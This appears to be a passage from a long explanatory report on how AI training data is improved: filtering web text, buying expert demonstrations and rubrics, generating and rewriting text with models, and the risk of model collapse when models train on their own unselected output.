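In September 2026, Patel and Han compared the gains from better data with the gains from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of training text and one open model recipe (the network's design and training procedure). They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, at compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

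They could not compare the models by their loss, because each had trained on different text. Instead, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and calculated how much an improvement reduced the computation needed to reach the same score. If reaching a score takes 10¹⁹ operations with the old text and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ with the new text, the new text is 12 times as efficient.

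| Improvement | 2019 | 2025 | Gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | OpenWebText | Ultra-FineWeb | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Model recipe | GPT-2 | OLMo-2 | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Both together | | | About 15x | 1.57x |

OpenWebText contains about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Ultra-FineWeb has about a trillion English tokens. Its developers chose their classifier's training examples by testing how candidate data affected a model (*Ultra-FineWeb*, 2025).

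The difference in dataset size probably mattered little. Under the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on just under six billion tokens, and even OpenWebText contains that many. Most of the 12.0x should therefore come from the choice of text, so the experiment is good evidence for the premise at this scale.

The two gains do not multiply. Their product is 44x, but Patel and Han's joint figure of 1.57x a year compounds to only about 15x over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because, at one budget, adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That does not make the savings in computation independent, and it would be wrong to divide progress between data and models in the ratio 12.0 to 3.7.

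The choice of benchmarks also favours some kinds of text. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the result.

Small runs are also a poor test of better recipes, because many recipe improvements keep very large runs from becoming unstable or impossibly slow, which is hardly a problem at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han also warn that they did only limited tuning of the training settings, so the recipe figures are less certain than their error bars suggest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most measured software progress might come from data quality, but notes that different assumptions could change some estimates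 almost tenfold.

### Filtering matters less for large models

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the biggest training runs, which is 50 million times Patel and Han's largest budget. The paper gives reason to doubt that filtering helps as much at that scale.

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest version kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured how well the models predicted other text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered sample. Even adding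 pages with their words in random order tended to help these larger models after enough training, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text would beat using one standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens. The threshold is also above the 10²⁹ FLOP that they cite as a forecast for training runs in 2030, so filtering should remain useful for some years. Stricter filters can fail at much lower compute. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), training on only the top quality tier made results worse beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, apparently because the model had exhausted the good text and begun to overfit. Keeping the weaker text and labeling its quality worked better.

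These results show only that a large model can learn from good pages with bad ones mixed in, because the unfiltered sample includes every page that the filters would have kept. They don't show that good pages are unimportant. Mohri and colleagues also expect factual errors to do harm if they are common enough. But for developers of large models, better filters bring diminishing returns, and the obvious alternative is to buy text that the web does not contain.

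### What developers buy from experts

In *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*, El Chmouri (2025) reported for Bloomberg on Project Mercury, a secretive OpenAI programme. More than 100 former investment bankers, from firms including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, were writing prompts and building financial models in Excel for transactions such as stock-market listings. OpenAI paid them $150 an hour and expected one model a week. A reviewer commented on each model, and the banker fixed any problems before it went into OpenAI's systems. The instructions covered formatting details such as margins and italics for percentages. El Chmouri relied on documents and an unnamed source. OpenAI did not confirm the details but said it works with experts, hired through outside suppliers, to improve and evaluate its models.

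The bankers' spreadsheets are demonstrations, which give a model finished work to imitate, sometimes with the reasoning behind it. Experts also write grading rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, so that a person or another model can score many answers to the same task. And they help build task environments, such as simulated software in which a model can attempt a job and a program can check the result.

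*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. It also explains that models still need demonstrations even when they can practise by themselves, because practice only works if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries has only a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Demonstrations can raise its success rate enough for practice to work.

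The market for such experts has become large. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits them, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91% of this came from developers of AI models, and Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Emarat Al Youm's *تدريب" الذكاء الاصطناعي و"زرع المعلومات في رأسه* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Mercor pays some 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day. This is plausible, because two thirds of Mercor's revenue in June was about $3.7 million a day.

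Advertised rates can be much higher than what most contractors earn. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives $400 an hour for attorneys, and Emarat Al Youm reports that Mercor's competitor Surge AI has offered venture capital partners up to $1,000. Mercor pays about $105 an hour on average. At that rate, $4 million a day buys about 38,000 hours of work. If every hour produced 1,000 tokens of finished text, a year of this work would yield 14 billion tokens. That is only about 1% of FineWeb-Edu, so developers must be buying expert work for something other than its volume.

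These prices show that developers value the work, but they don't measure how much a model learns from it. The evidence on that is anecdotal. Emarat Al Youm describes a speech and language specialist who found that, within weeks, a model had learned enough from her corrections to depend on her less. The newspaper also reports that projects in a speciality tend to shrink once the model has learned the skill, as one would expect if the model were approaching the limit of what those experts can teach.

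### Why both methods stop at the ceiling

A filter can raise the average quality of a dataset only by removing text that is below average. As the filter gets stricter, less text remains, and the average approaches the quality of the best page in the dataset but cannot exceed it.

Paid experts can write new pages, but they can demonstrate only skills that experts have. A reviewer may catch a banker's mistakes, which can make the final spreadsheet better than the banker's usual work, but the reviewer cannot add a technique that no banker knows.

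Paid work may fall well short of the best that people can do. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist says that a client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that contractors who ran over lost their pay. Specialists are unlikely to do their best work under such limits. Developers could therefore still improve their data by giving good people more time, but only up to the level of the best human work.

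### Tasks that the expert cannot solve

An expert can provide something better than a demonstration by setting a task and a way to check the answer. Suppose an experienced dispatcher is planning the delivery of 200 parcels with 12 vans, and her best plan covers 1,000 kilometres. She can help write a short program that confirms every parcel arrives and adds up the distance. If a model proposes thousands of plans and the shortest valid one covers 940 kilometres, the developer can train the model on a plan the dispatcher could not have produced, as with other checked answers.

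Forethought holds that human experts already build environments that yield data better than human work. Whether an environment does so depends on what it rewards. Forethought mentions Mechanize, a start-up that turns existing software into exercises for models. A model rewarded only for reproducing the original program can at best match the people who wrote it, but if the exercise also rewards faster code that passes the same tests, the model can surpass them.

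Setting tasks also makes better use of an expert's time, because one task can support hundreds or thousands of attempts. But the tasks have to stay difficult. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* describes Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI. He writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets an answer within half an hour. Grechuk may be able to solve these problems himself, so this is not a clear case of exceeding the ceiling, but it suggests that even specialists struggle to judge which tasks will still teach a model anything.

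The exception is strongest where a check does not rely on the expert's opinion of the answer. The dispatcher's program measures distance, so it will accept a route that looks strange to her. A lawyer who writes a rubric for a legal memo, by contrast, has to list the points a good memo should make. Two memos that make all of them get the same score, even if one also contains a better argument the lawyer had not thought of. The better memo scores lower if that argument replaces a listed point.

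## Synthetic textbooks and rewritten web pages

Developers can get around the limits of filters and paid experts by having a language model write the text. The model can write from scratch, given a topic and instructions, or rewrite an existing web page in a more useful form. Developers then use the result for imitation training, as they do with human text.

### A web page before and after rewriting

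Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, introduced a rewriting method called WRAP. They asked an ordinary language model to paraphrase web pages in a set style, such as "like Wikipedia" or as questions and answers, and trained new models on the originals and the paraphrases together. Here is an invented page of the kind that might go in:

> HOME | SHOP | ABOUT. hi all!! finally worked out why pasta takes foreverrr at our cabin lol. we're at 2000 m and water boils at about 93 up there, not 100. got a pressure cooker, sorted. SUBSCRIBE for more cabin tips

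And here is what a model might make of it:

> Why does pasta take longer to cook at high altitude? Water boils at a lower temperature there, about 93 °C at 2,000 metres compared with 100 °C at sea level. A pressure cooker solves the problem because water boils at a higher temperature under pressure.

The rewrite adds only two pieces of information, both of which the model learned from other pages: that the 100 °C applies at sea level, and why a pressure cooker helps. If the model had got the explanation wrong, the rewrite would contain an error that the blogger never made. The other changes are to form. The menu and the chatter are gone, and the answer now follows a question, as in a conversation with a user.

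*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why synthetic text can be easier to learn from. First, if a fact appears only in forum posts in the training data, the model will treat it as unlikely to come up in a conversation, because the two kinds of text look so different. Second, a person may write the answer to a mathematics problem before the working, so a model that predicts the text from left to right has to produce the answer without the working. Generated text rarely has this problem, because the generator also had to choose each token from the ones before it.

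Maini and colleagues found that WRAP made training about three times faster on C4, a noisy collection of web pages. NVIDIA used the method in *Nemotron-CC* (2024) and added more formats, including multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and logic problems. The part of that dataset made from the best pages holds 1.5 trillion tokens, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a research post from DatologyAI, which sells data curation.

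DatologyAI also lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers report using rewriting heavily or gaining from it, but the evidence for this is uneven. For Grok, DatologyAI cites an announcement by its developer, xAI, that a future version would rewrite all human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors". That would be a much bigger achievement than cleaning up existing web pages.

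### Phi-1 and its textbooks

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to write training text from scratch. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, to write short Python programs. They thought most public code was poor teaching material, since much of it depends on other files or only sets constants or lays out buttons. They filtered public code down to six billion tokens, then had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

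A model given the same request repeatedly tends to write the same book each time. To get variety, Gunasekar and colleagues asked for textbooks on different topics and for different readers, and for exercises with different function names.

Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. That was about six problems more than GPT-3.5, the model that wrote its textbooks, which had a reported score of 47%. The exercises alone raised phi-1's score from 29% to 51%. Each exercise, like each HumanEval problem, requires a function that fits a written description. The researchers removed exercises that resembled the test problems, but the model had still been trained on the same kind of task. The textbooks added less. In a smaller model, filtering the code raised the score from 12% to 18%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%.

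The textbooks were not better than good human ones either. One sample lesson, written by GPT-3.5, teaches the reader to recognise a singular matrix by checking whether its computed determinant is exactly zero. Rounding errors make that check unreliable, which a careful human author would have pointed out.

### Phi-4 and its teacher

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, beat its main teacher, OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4o, on two of the tests below and lost on the others. To train it, Abdin and colleagues generated about 400 billion tokens of text in 50 broad types, working from passages of human books, web pages and code.

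| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result. Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on the American school mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after Abdin and colleagues had collected all their training data. But Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, also beat GPT-4o on MATH, scoring 75.6%. It too did poorly on SimpleQA, scoring 5.4%, so phi-4's poor memory for facts probably has more to do with its size than with its synthetic data.

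Abdin and colleagues take the wins as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. They are right if distillation means copying a teacher's ordinary answers, because they also selected among answers. For many questions, they generated several independent answers and kept the most common one. They discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers were entirely inconsistent. As with the chess moves, the most common answer could be more accurate than a typical single answer.

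They also checked generated code by running it against tests. In another check, they had a model write instructions for an existing human-written program and then recreate the program from those instructions. They kept the pair only if the two programs matched closely.

To train Phi-4, Abdin and colleagues also collected tens of millions of problems and solutions written by people, and they found that the model learned substantially more from human questions than from synthetic ones. They changed the later stages of training too, so the test scores do not show how much of Phi-4's lead over GPT-4o came from generated text.

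### Mixing rewritten and ordinary pages

A fair test of generated text has to change only the text and keep the model and training method the same. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues ran such a test in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), using more than 1,000 models of up to three billion parameters. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, rewrite pages from Common Crawl, either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They also had it write textbooks from scratch, using keywords from the same pages as topics. They measured how well models trained on different mixtures of text predicted other English text.

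Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture did far better than either. With one third rewritten text and two thirds web text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster in the larger runs. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones.

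Part of the explanation is that rewriting loses some words. Kang and colleagues found that each source of text lacked some tokens that were common in the test text, such as words from Danish or Turkish, and that models predicted those tokens badly. Mixing sources fills some of the gaps. But ordinary web text had the word frequencies closest to the test text and still did worse than the mixtures, so something else about the rewritten pages must have helped.

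The baseline in these experiments was unfiltered web text, so filtering alone would probably have given some of the gain. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well. They scored models on predicting what people write, so their test could not reward training text for being better than human writing.

DatologyAI reports similar speed-ups for its rewriting system, BeyondWeb. A model with eight billion parameters needed 23 billion tokens of a mixture with 40% rewritten text to match its performance after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset, a speed-up of 7.7 times. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the comparison favours BeyondWeb because it started from carefully selected pages, while RedPajama has had little filtering. The speed-up was 2.7 times against the NVIDIA data, which also started from selected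 pages.

None of these speed-ups accounts for the computation spent on rewriting, but *RePro* (2025) includes it. The paper compared two models, each with a billion parameters, using the same total computation for both. One trained on pages that a small model had rewritten, and the other trained on four passes through the best human pages in the pool. The rewritten pages gave better results in all five categories of task.

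### How long the gains last

Rewriting a web page, however many times, adds no new facts to it. Microsoft Research Asia's *SynthLLM* gives one estimate of when more synthetic data stops helping much. The system picks out concepts from many web documents, combines them into new questions and has open models answer them. Models fine-tuned on these questions and answers levelled off in performance at around 300 billion tokens, and more data brought only minor gains. A model with eight billion parameters came close to its best at one trillion tokens, while a model with three billion needed four trillion to do so.

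Variety affects how soon this happens. DatologyAI found that models trained on only one kind of generated text, such as textbooks or questions and answers, improved early and then stalled, while its own mixture of formats kept helping. More recent work tries to improve the content as well as the wording. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports gains from organising synthetic textbooks as whole books. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which presents an open collection of synthetic science text, points out that standard question sets keep only the correct solution, so the model has to infer why the other answers are wrong.

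### Larger generators and Karpathy's staircase

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed a much larger role for generated text in a July 2024 post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. He argued that models are so large because training forces them to memorise the internet. Human text mixes demonstrations of thinking with masses of facts, so a model has to absorb the facts to learn the thinking. He expected models to grow before they could shrink, because a large model is needed to rework the data into a better form.

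He called this "a staircase of improvement", in which each model helps write the next one's training data until developers have a "perfect training set". He said that even GPT-2, trained on that set, would be strong by the standards of 2024, though it might not reproduce every chemistry fact.

Phi-4 is a small model that learned to reason from text written by a larger one, GPT-4o, and it remembers few facts. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes how NVIDIA in turn used phi-4 to write mathematical dialogues for training its own model, in formats such as debates and interviews.

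For each generation of models to keep improving on the last, though, better models have to write better training data. Three groups have tested this for rewritten text by varying the size of the model that does the rewriting. One of these tests is in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto, 2025).

| Experiment | Up to 8 billion parameters | From 8 to 70 billion |
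|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 8 billion consistently better than 3 billion | No gain, and worse for Wikipedia-style rewrites |
| DatologyAI | 1 to 3 billion adds 1.5 points, 3 to 8 billion adds 0.4 | Not tested |
| Kotha and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion adds 3.8% | Adds 1.2% |

A generator's general ability did not predict how useful its rewrites were either. DatologyAI compared four generators with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the most useful rewrites. Kotha and colleagues first trained the generator on the documents to improve its knowledge of the subject, but its rewrites were no more helpful. They concluded that rewriting looks like a poor way to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each model would produce a better successor.

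These experiments used small student models and short training runs, and a larger student might benefit more from a better generator. But the result makes sense, because turning the cabin post into a clear answer takes little skill, and a model that already does it well has little room to improve.

A better teacher model should help more when it writes text from scratch than when it rewrites web pages, because it has to supply the content. Phi-4 scored 80.4% on MATH, up from 44.6% for phi-3, which has a nearly identical network. But Abdin and colleagues changed the teacher, the ways of generating text and the later training together, so the better teacher may explain only part of the gain.

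Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, reports that a model with a fixed amount of human text can improve by generating more training text for itself, without copying any existing assistant model. This is encouraging, but one round of improvement does not show that the next would be as large. So far, the evidence mostly shows small models catching up with large ones. There is much less evidence that synthetic data would improve the largest model further.

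### MAI-Thinking-1, trained without generated text

Another part of Microsoft, Microsoft AI, took the opposite approach. Its June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a model whose initial training used 30 trillion tokens and no text from language models. The developers also tried to remove AI-written pages from the material they collected. When they used a language model to clean up documents, it could delete text but not add any. A further 3.55 trillion tokens of training, meant to strengthen science, mathematics and code, came from the same collection of human-written text.

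Microsoft AI says capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It acknowledges that distillation is faster, but argues that a model that learns by imitating another is harder to steer and less robust during long reinforcement learning. This is a statement of principle, not an experimental result. It is mainly an argument against copying other companies' models, and applies less to a rewriter that only tidies up human pages. Microsoft AI does let the model learn from its own output later, when it attempts problems and receives feedback on the results.

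MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on a 2025 mathematics competition, so a developer can build a strong reasoning model without synthetic text in the early stages. Before reinforcement learning, its base model also predicted held-out code, science, mathematics and question-answering text slightly better than the base model of Kimi K2, which is of similar size. DatologyAI counts Kimi K2 among the users of rewriting, but the two models differ in many other ways and Microsoft AI chose the tests, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rewriting. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model, did better than both.

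An experiment at Microsoft AI gives a reason to be careful with small-scale results on rewriting. Researchers there trained two large models on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science text and one with extra code. The science-heavy mixture did better on science in small models and early in the large run, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it halfway through. The researchers suspect the cause was two science sources with many near-duplicates and little variety, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. Ten rewrites of one page are also near-duplicates in a sense, so the speed-ups from rewriting measured on models of one to eight billion parameters could shrink in a much longer run.

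### Better than the source, or easier to learn from

A rewritten page could help a model because its content is better than the original's, or because the same content is easier to learn from. DatologyAI's smaller experiments come close to separating these explanations. Its researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. In nearly every run, half of the text was good web pages, and they varied the other half.

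| The other half of the training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same good pages again | 45.5% |
| Ordinary web pages | 45.6% |
| Summaries of the good pages | 46.7% |
| Textbooks, posts and stories by a larger model | 47.1% |
| Ordinary web pages, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The same good pages, rewritten | 49.2% |

Training on rewritten versions of the good pages raised the score by 3.7 points more than training on the pages themselves a second time, although both runs drew on the same human sources. The rewriter may have added some knowledge of its own, like the remark about the pressure cooker. But more knowledgeable generators didn't produce clearly better data, which suggests that added knowledge wasn't the main benefit. Matching the style of the tests doesn't seem to explain much either. When DatologyAI raised the share of real conversational pages from under 4% to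 50%, the score rose by less than one point.

Kotha and colleagues used no stronger teacher model, and instead had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite a small set of articles many times, then trained it on the results. Its score on questions about the articles improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% from training on the originals for the same number of tokens. The same model produced the rewrites and was trained on them, so the gain must have come from seeing the same content in many different wordings. Each doubling of the number of rewrites improved the score by about the same amount, even after hundreds of rewrites.

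Rewriting therefore mainly makes text easier to learn from. It also turns careless pages into better examples of clear explanation, which brings the data closer to good human writing but not beyond it. The content still depends on the source. Abdin and colleagues found that even minor errors in the human source text could badly damage the documents generated from it.

The easiest way to see how much a model can get from a source is to let it look things up. Kotha and colleagues cite a system that retrieves passages from the articles and shows them to the model with each question. This improved the score by about 22%, more than training on rewrites of the articles did. On anatomy questions, the same kind of lookup in a textbook improved the score by 12.6%, while training on rewrites of the textbook improved it by at most 3%.

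## Model collapse when output is not selected

A rewritten page is still based on something a person wrote. If a developer instead trains a second model on the first model's output, a third on the second's, and so on, each model's errors can pass to the next and build up. When this leads to model collapse, the models usually lose rare content first and become less accurate later.

### Nine generations of a small language model

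Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published the best-known demonstration in the journal Nature. They took OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a set of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on such articles fell from 115 to 34. They then made each new generation in three steps:

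1. They cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens.
2. The latest model wrote the 64 tokens that it expected after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original.
3. They fine-tuned the next model on the artificial dataset.

When no original text stayed in the training set, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The first model scored 34, so perplexity most likely rose to between 54 and 62, which is still better than the 115 of a model with no fine-tuning. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

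Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly wrote text that was very likely under the first model, but they also wrote some that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity.

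The models in the experiment generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse faster. Beam search tracks several continuations at once (here five) and returns the most probable one. Like a low temperature, it favours common outputs. This helped the chess models, but in a training set it removes the less common text that the next model needs.

### Why a refitted bell curve shrinks

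A model's output can omit rare content even if its training was perfect, because any dataset it writes is finite. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 new documents. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model, trained only on those documents, cannot learn the fact. Shumailov and colleagues show that in an idealised setting, if each model is trained only on the previous model's output, eventually only one item survives.

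The same thing happens to a bell curve. Suppose people's heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, which is a variance of 100. A simple "model" of these heights measures 100 people and fits a bell curve to them. The next model draws 100 heights from that curve and fits its own, and so on. The 100 heights always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small:

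E[fitted variance] = (1 − 1/100) × previous variance

After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original, so the standard deviation falls from 10 cm to about 6 cm. In the original population, one person in 740 is taller than 200 cm. If the average stays at 170 cm, the proportion in the last model's output is about one in three million.

Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which makes the fitted variance right on average. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability one. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a gain of 20% followed by a loss of 20% leaves 96% of the original variance. With 100 samples, a typical run loses about 1% of its variance per generation, while a few runs with large gains keep the average from falling.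 *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves that the variance shrinks to zero for any fixed sample size of three or more.

Larger samples slow the process greatly. With a million heights per generation, losing 1% of the variance would take about 10,000 generations. But a large text dataset contains many facts that appear only once or twice, and the sample for each of those facts is always small.

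### Adding to the real data instead of replacing it

Developers do not normally throw away their old data when they generate more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether this matters. They trained small language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic.) Each model then wrote a new set of stories of the same size. In one version the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they joined them. Lower losses are better:

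| Model | First generation | Fourth generation, data replaced | Fourth generation, data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, writing at a temperature of 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Replacing the original data with model output caused collapse in every case, while adding model output to the original data prevented it. Sampling at the low temperature made collapse far worse, which supports the suspicion about beam search.

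Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy measurements. If c is the error of the first model, trained only on real data, the expected error of the nth is

- c × n, if new data replace the old
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if new data join the old

If each new batch of data is added to the earlier ones, the squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise adds only 1/n² of the original error. After ten generations, the error is 1.55 times the original if data accumulate and ten times the original if each batch replaces the last.

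Although the error in this formula is bounded, the first model is still the best of the series, and each later one is slightly worse. Keeping the real data limits the damage, but the loop has no way to separate good outputs from bad ones. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise cites research in which accumulating synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

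The language models' losses fell slightly when data accumulated, probably because the models trained for longer. By the fourth generation, they were training on four times as much text, and so for four times as many steps. They would have improved more from extra passes through the original stories. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a fifth of the stories, accumulation lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training the first model on three passes through the original stories lowered it to 1.99.

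### What selection changes

None of these loops had a verifier. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) added one in *Beyond Model Collapse*, starting with a linear algebra problem. They trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true one.

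The model's usual answer was correct for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was correct for 60% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct for only 19%. So the model could often produce a correct answer, but its probability ratings did not reliably identify it.

They next had the model answer millions of new matrices and trained fresh transformers on the results. Without selection, a transformer trained on ten million answers did worse than the model that had written them. When the researchers kept only correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried verifiers that let some wrong answers through, and found that one measure predicted which verifiers would work:

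p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Here φ is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. p* is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0.5 for random selection. Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and two possible answers per question, training succeeds completely if the generator's error rate is below p* and fails completely if it is above p*.

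At this threshold, exactly half of the accepted answers are correct. The verifier in the first section's example, which accepted every correct answer and 5% of the incorrect ones, has a p* of 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so it is good enough for a model that errs 90% of the time but not for one that errs 99% of the time. In the matrix experiment, the trained models began to outperform the generator at a p* of around 0.65, which is the value for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and just over half of the incorrect ones.

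The sharp threshold applies to questions with two possible answers. When a question has many possible wrong answers, correct ones could win even if they make up less than half of the total, as they did when chess players made different blunders.

Feng and colleagues also tried news summaries. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an eighth of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries. This model then summarised all the articles, and they trained new models on a selection of its output. They scored summaries by their word overlap with the human-written ones.

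- When they selected the summaries that overlapped most with the human ones, the new models always beat the generator. One trained on the best eighth even beat a model trained on every human summary in the collection.
- When Llama 2 selected the summaries it found most probable, the new model also beat the generator.
- When the newer Llama 3 did the selecting in the same way, the result was no better than a random choice, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself.

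The first result is an unusual case of generated data beating human data in training, although selecting the generated data required the human summaries. The score only measures how closely a summary resembles the human ones, so the result does not show that the generated summaries were better. In the second result, Llama 2 chose among articles that were not in its training set. These articles brought in new information, so the model did not improve without outside help. The third result suggests that a model that writes better may select worse, and p* predicted this before any training. Calculating p*, however, requires reference answers for at least a sample of the questions.

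### How little good data is enough

Selection cannot help with a question that the model never answers correctly. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, consider a loop that gets help from outside for such questions, and ask how good the help has to be. Their method resembles boosting, a classic technique that builds an accurate classifier out of many weak ones by concentrating each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Each round goes as follows:

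1. The model answers every question k times.
2. A verifier keeps one correct answer for each question that has any.
3. The remaining questions go to an outside source, such as a group of people, who get at least a share β of them right. Nobody needs to know which ones.
4. The developer adds both kinds of answer to the training data, with a small weight on the unchecked ones, and trains the model again.

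Amin and colleagues prove that, for any β above zero, the model eventually answers nearly every question correctly. If β is 10%, the outside source solves at least a tenth of the remaining questions each round, so fewer than 1% would remain after 44 rounds. The model also has to learn each correct answer well enough to repeat it in step 1, so that the verifier can find it among the wrong ones. Allowing for this, their formula gives 74 rounds and about 180 answers per question to reach 99% accuracy on 10,000 questions.

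The proof assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake and that the model reproduces its training data exactly. It also measures success on the same questions the model trained on, so it does not show that the model could answer new ones. For data better than human work, the most important assumption is that the outside source correctly answers a share β of *any* set of questions, including the hardest ones left at the end. If no person can answer those, β is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The model might still solve some by luck, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

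In their own experiments, concentrating scarce outside answers on the hardest questions did improve performance.

### Repeated retraining moves a model towards its verifier

Real verifiers make mistakes, some of them consistently in one direction. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) works out how such a verifier affects a model over many rounds. The paper starts with a bell curve, which heights can illustrate too, and builds up to its main theorem, which is about linear regression.

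1. The true average height is 170 cm. A developer measures a few dozen people and gets an estimate of 168.5 cm. The standard deviation is known to be 10 cm, so the model only has to learn the average.
2. The model generates a large number of heights from a bell curve centred on 168.5 cm.
3. The verifier accepts heights between 160 and 184 cm and rejects the rest. The middle of this range is 172 cm, so the verifier has a bias of 2 cm.
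4. The new estimate is the average of the accepted heights. The curve is centred below the middle of the range, so the verifier rejects more short heights than tall ones, and the estimate rises to 170.6 cm.
5. Repeating this gives 171.5 cm, then 171.8 cm, and eventually 172 cm.

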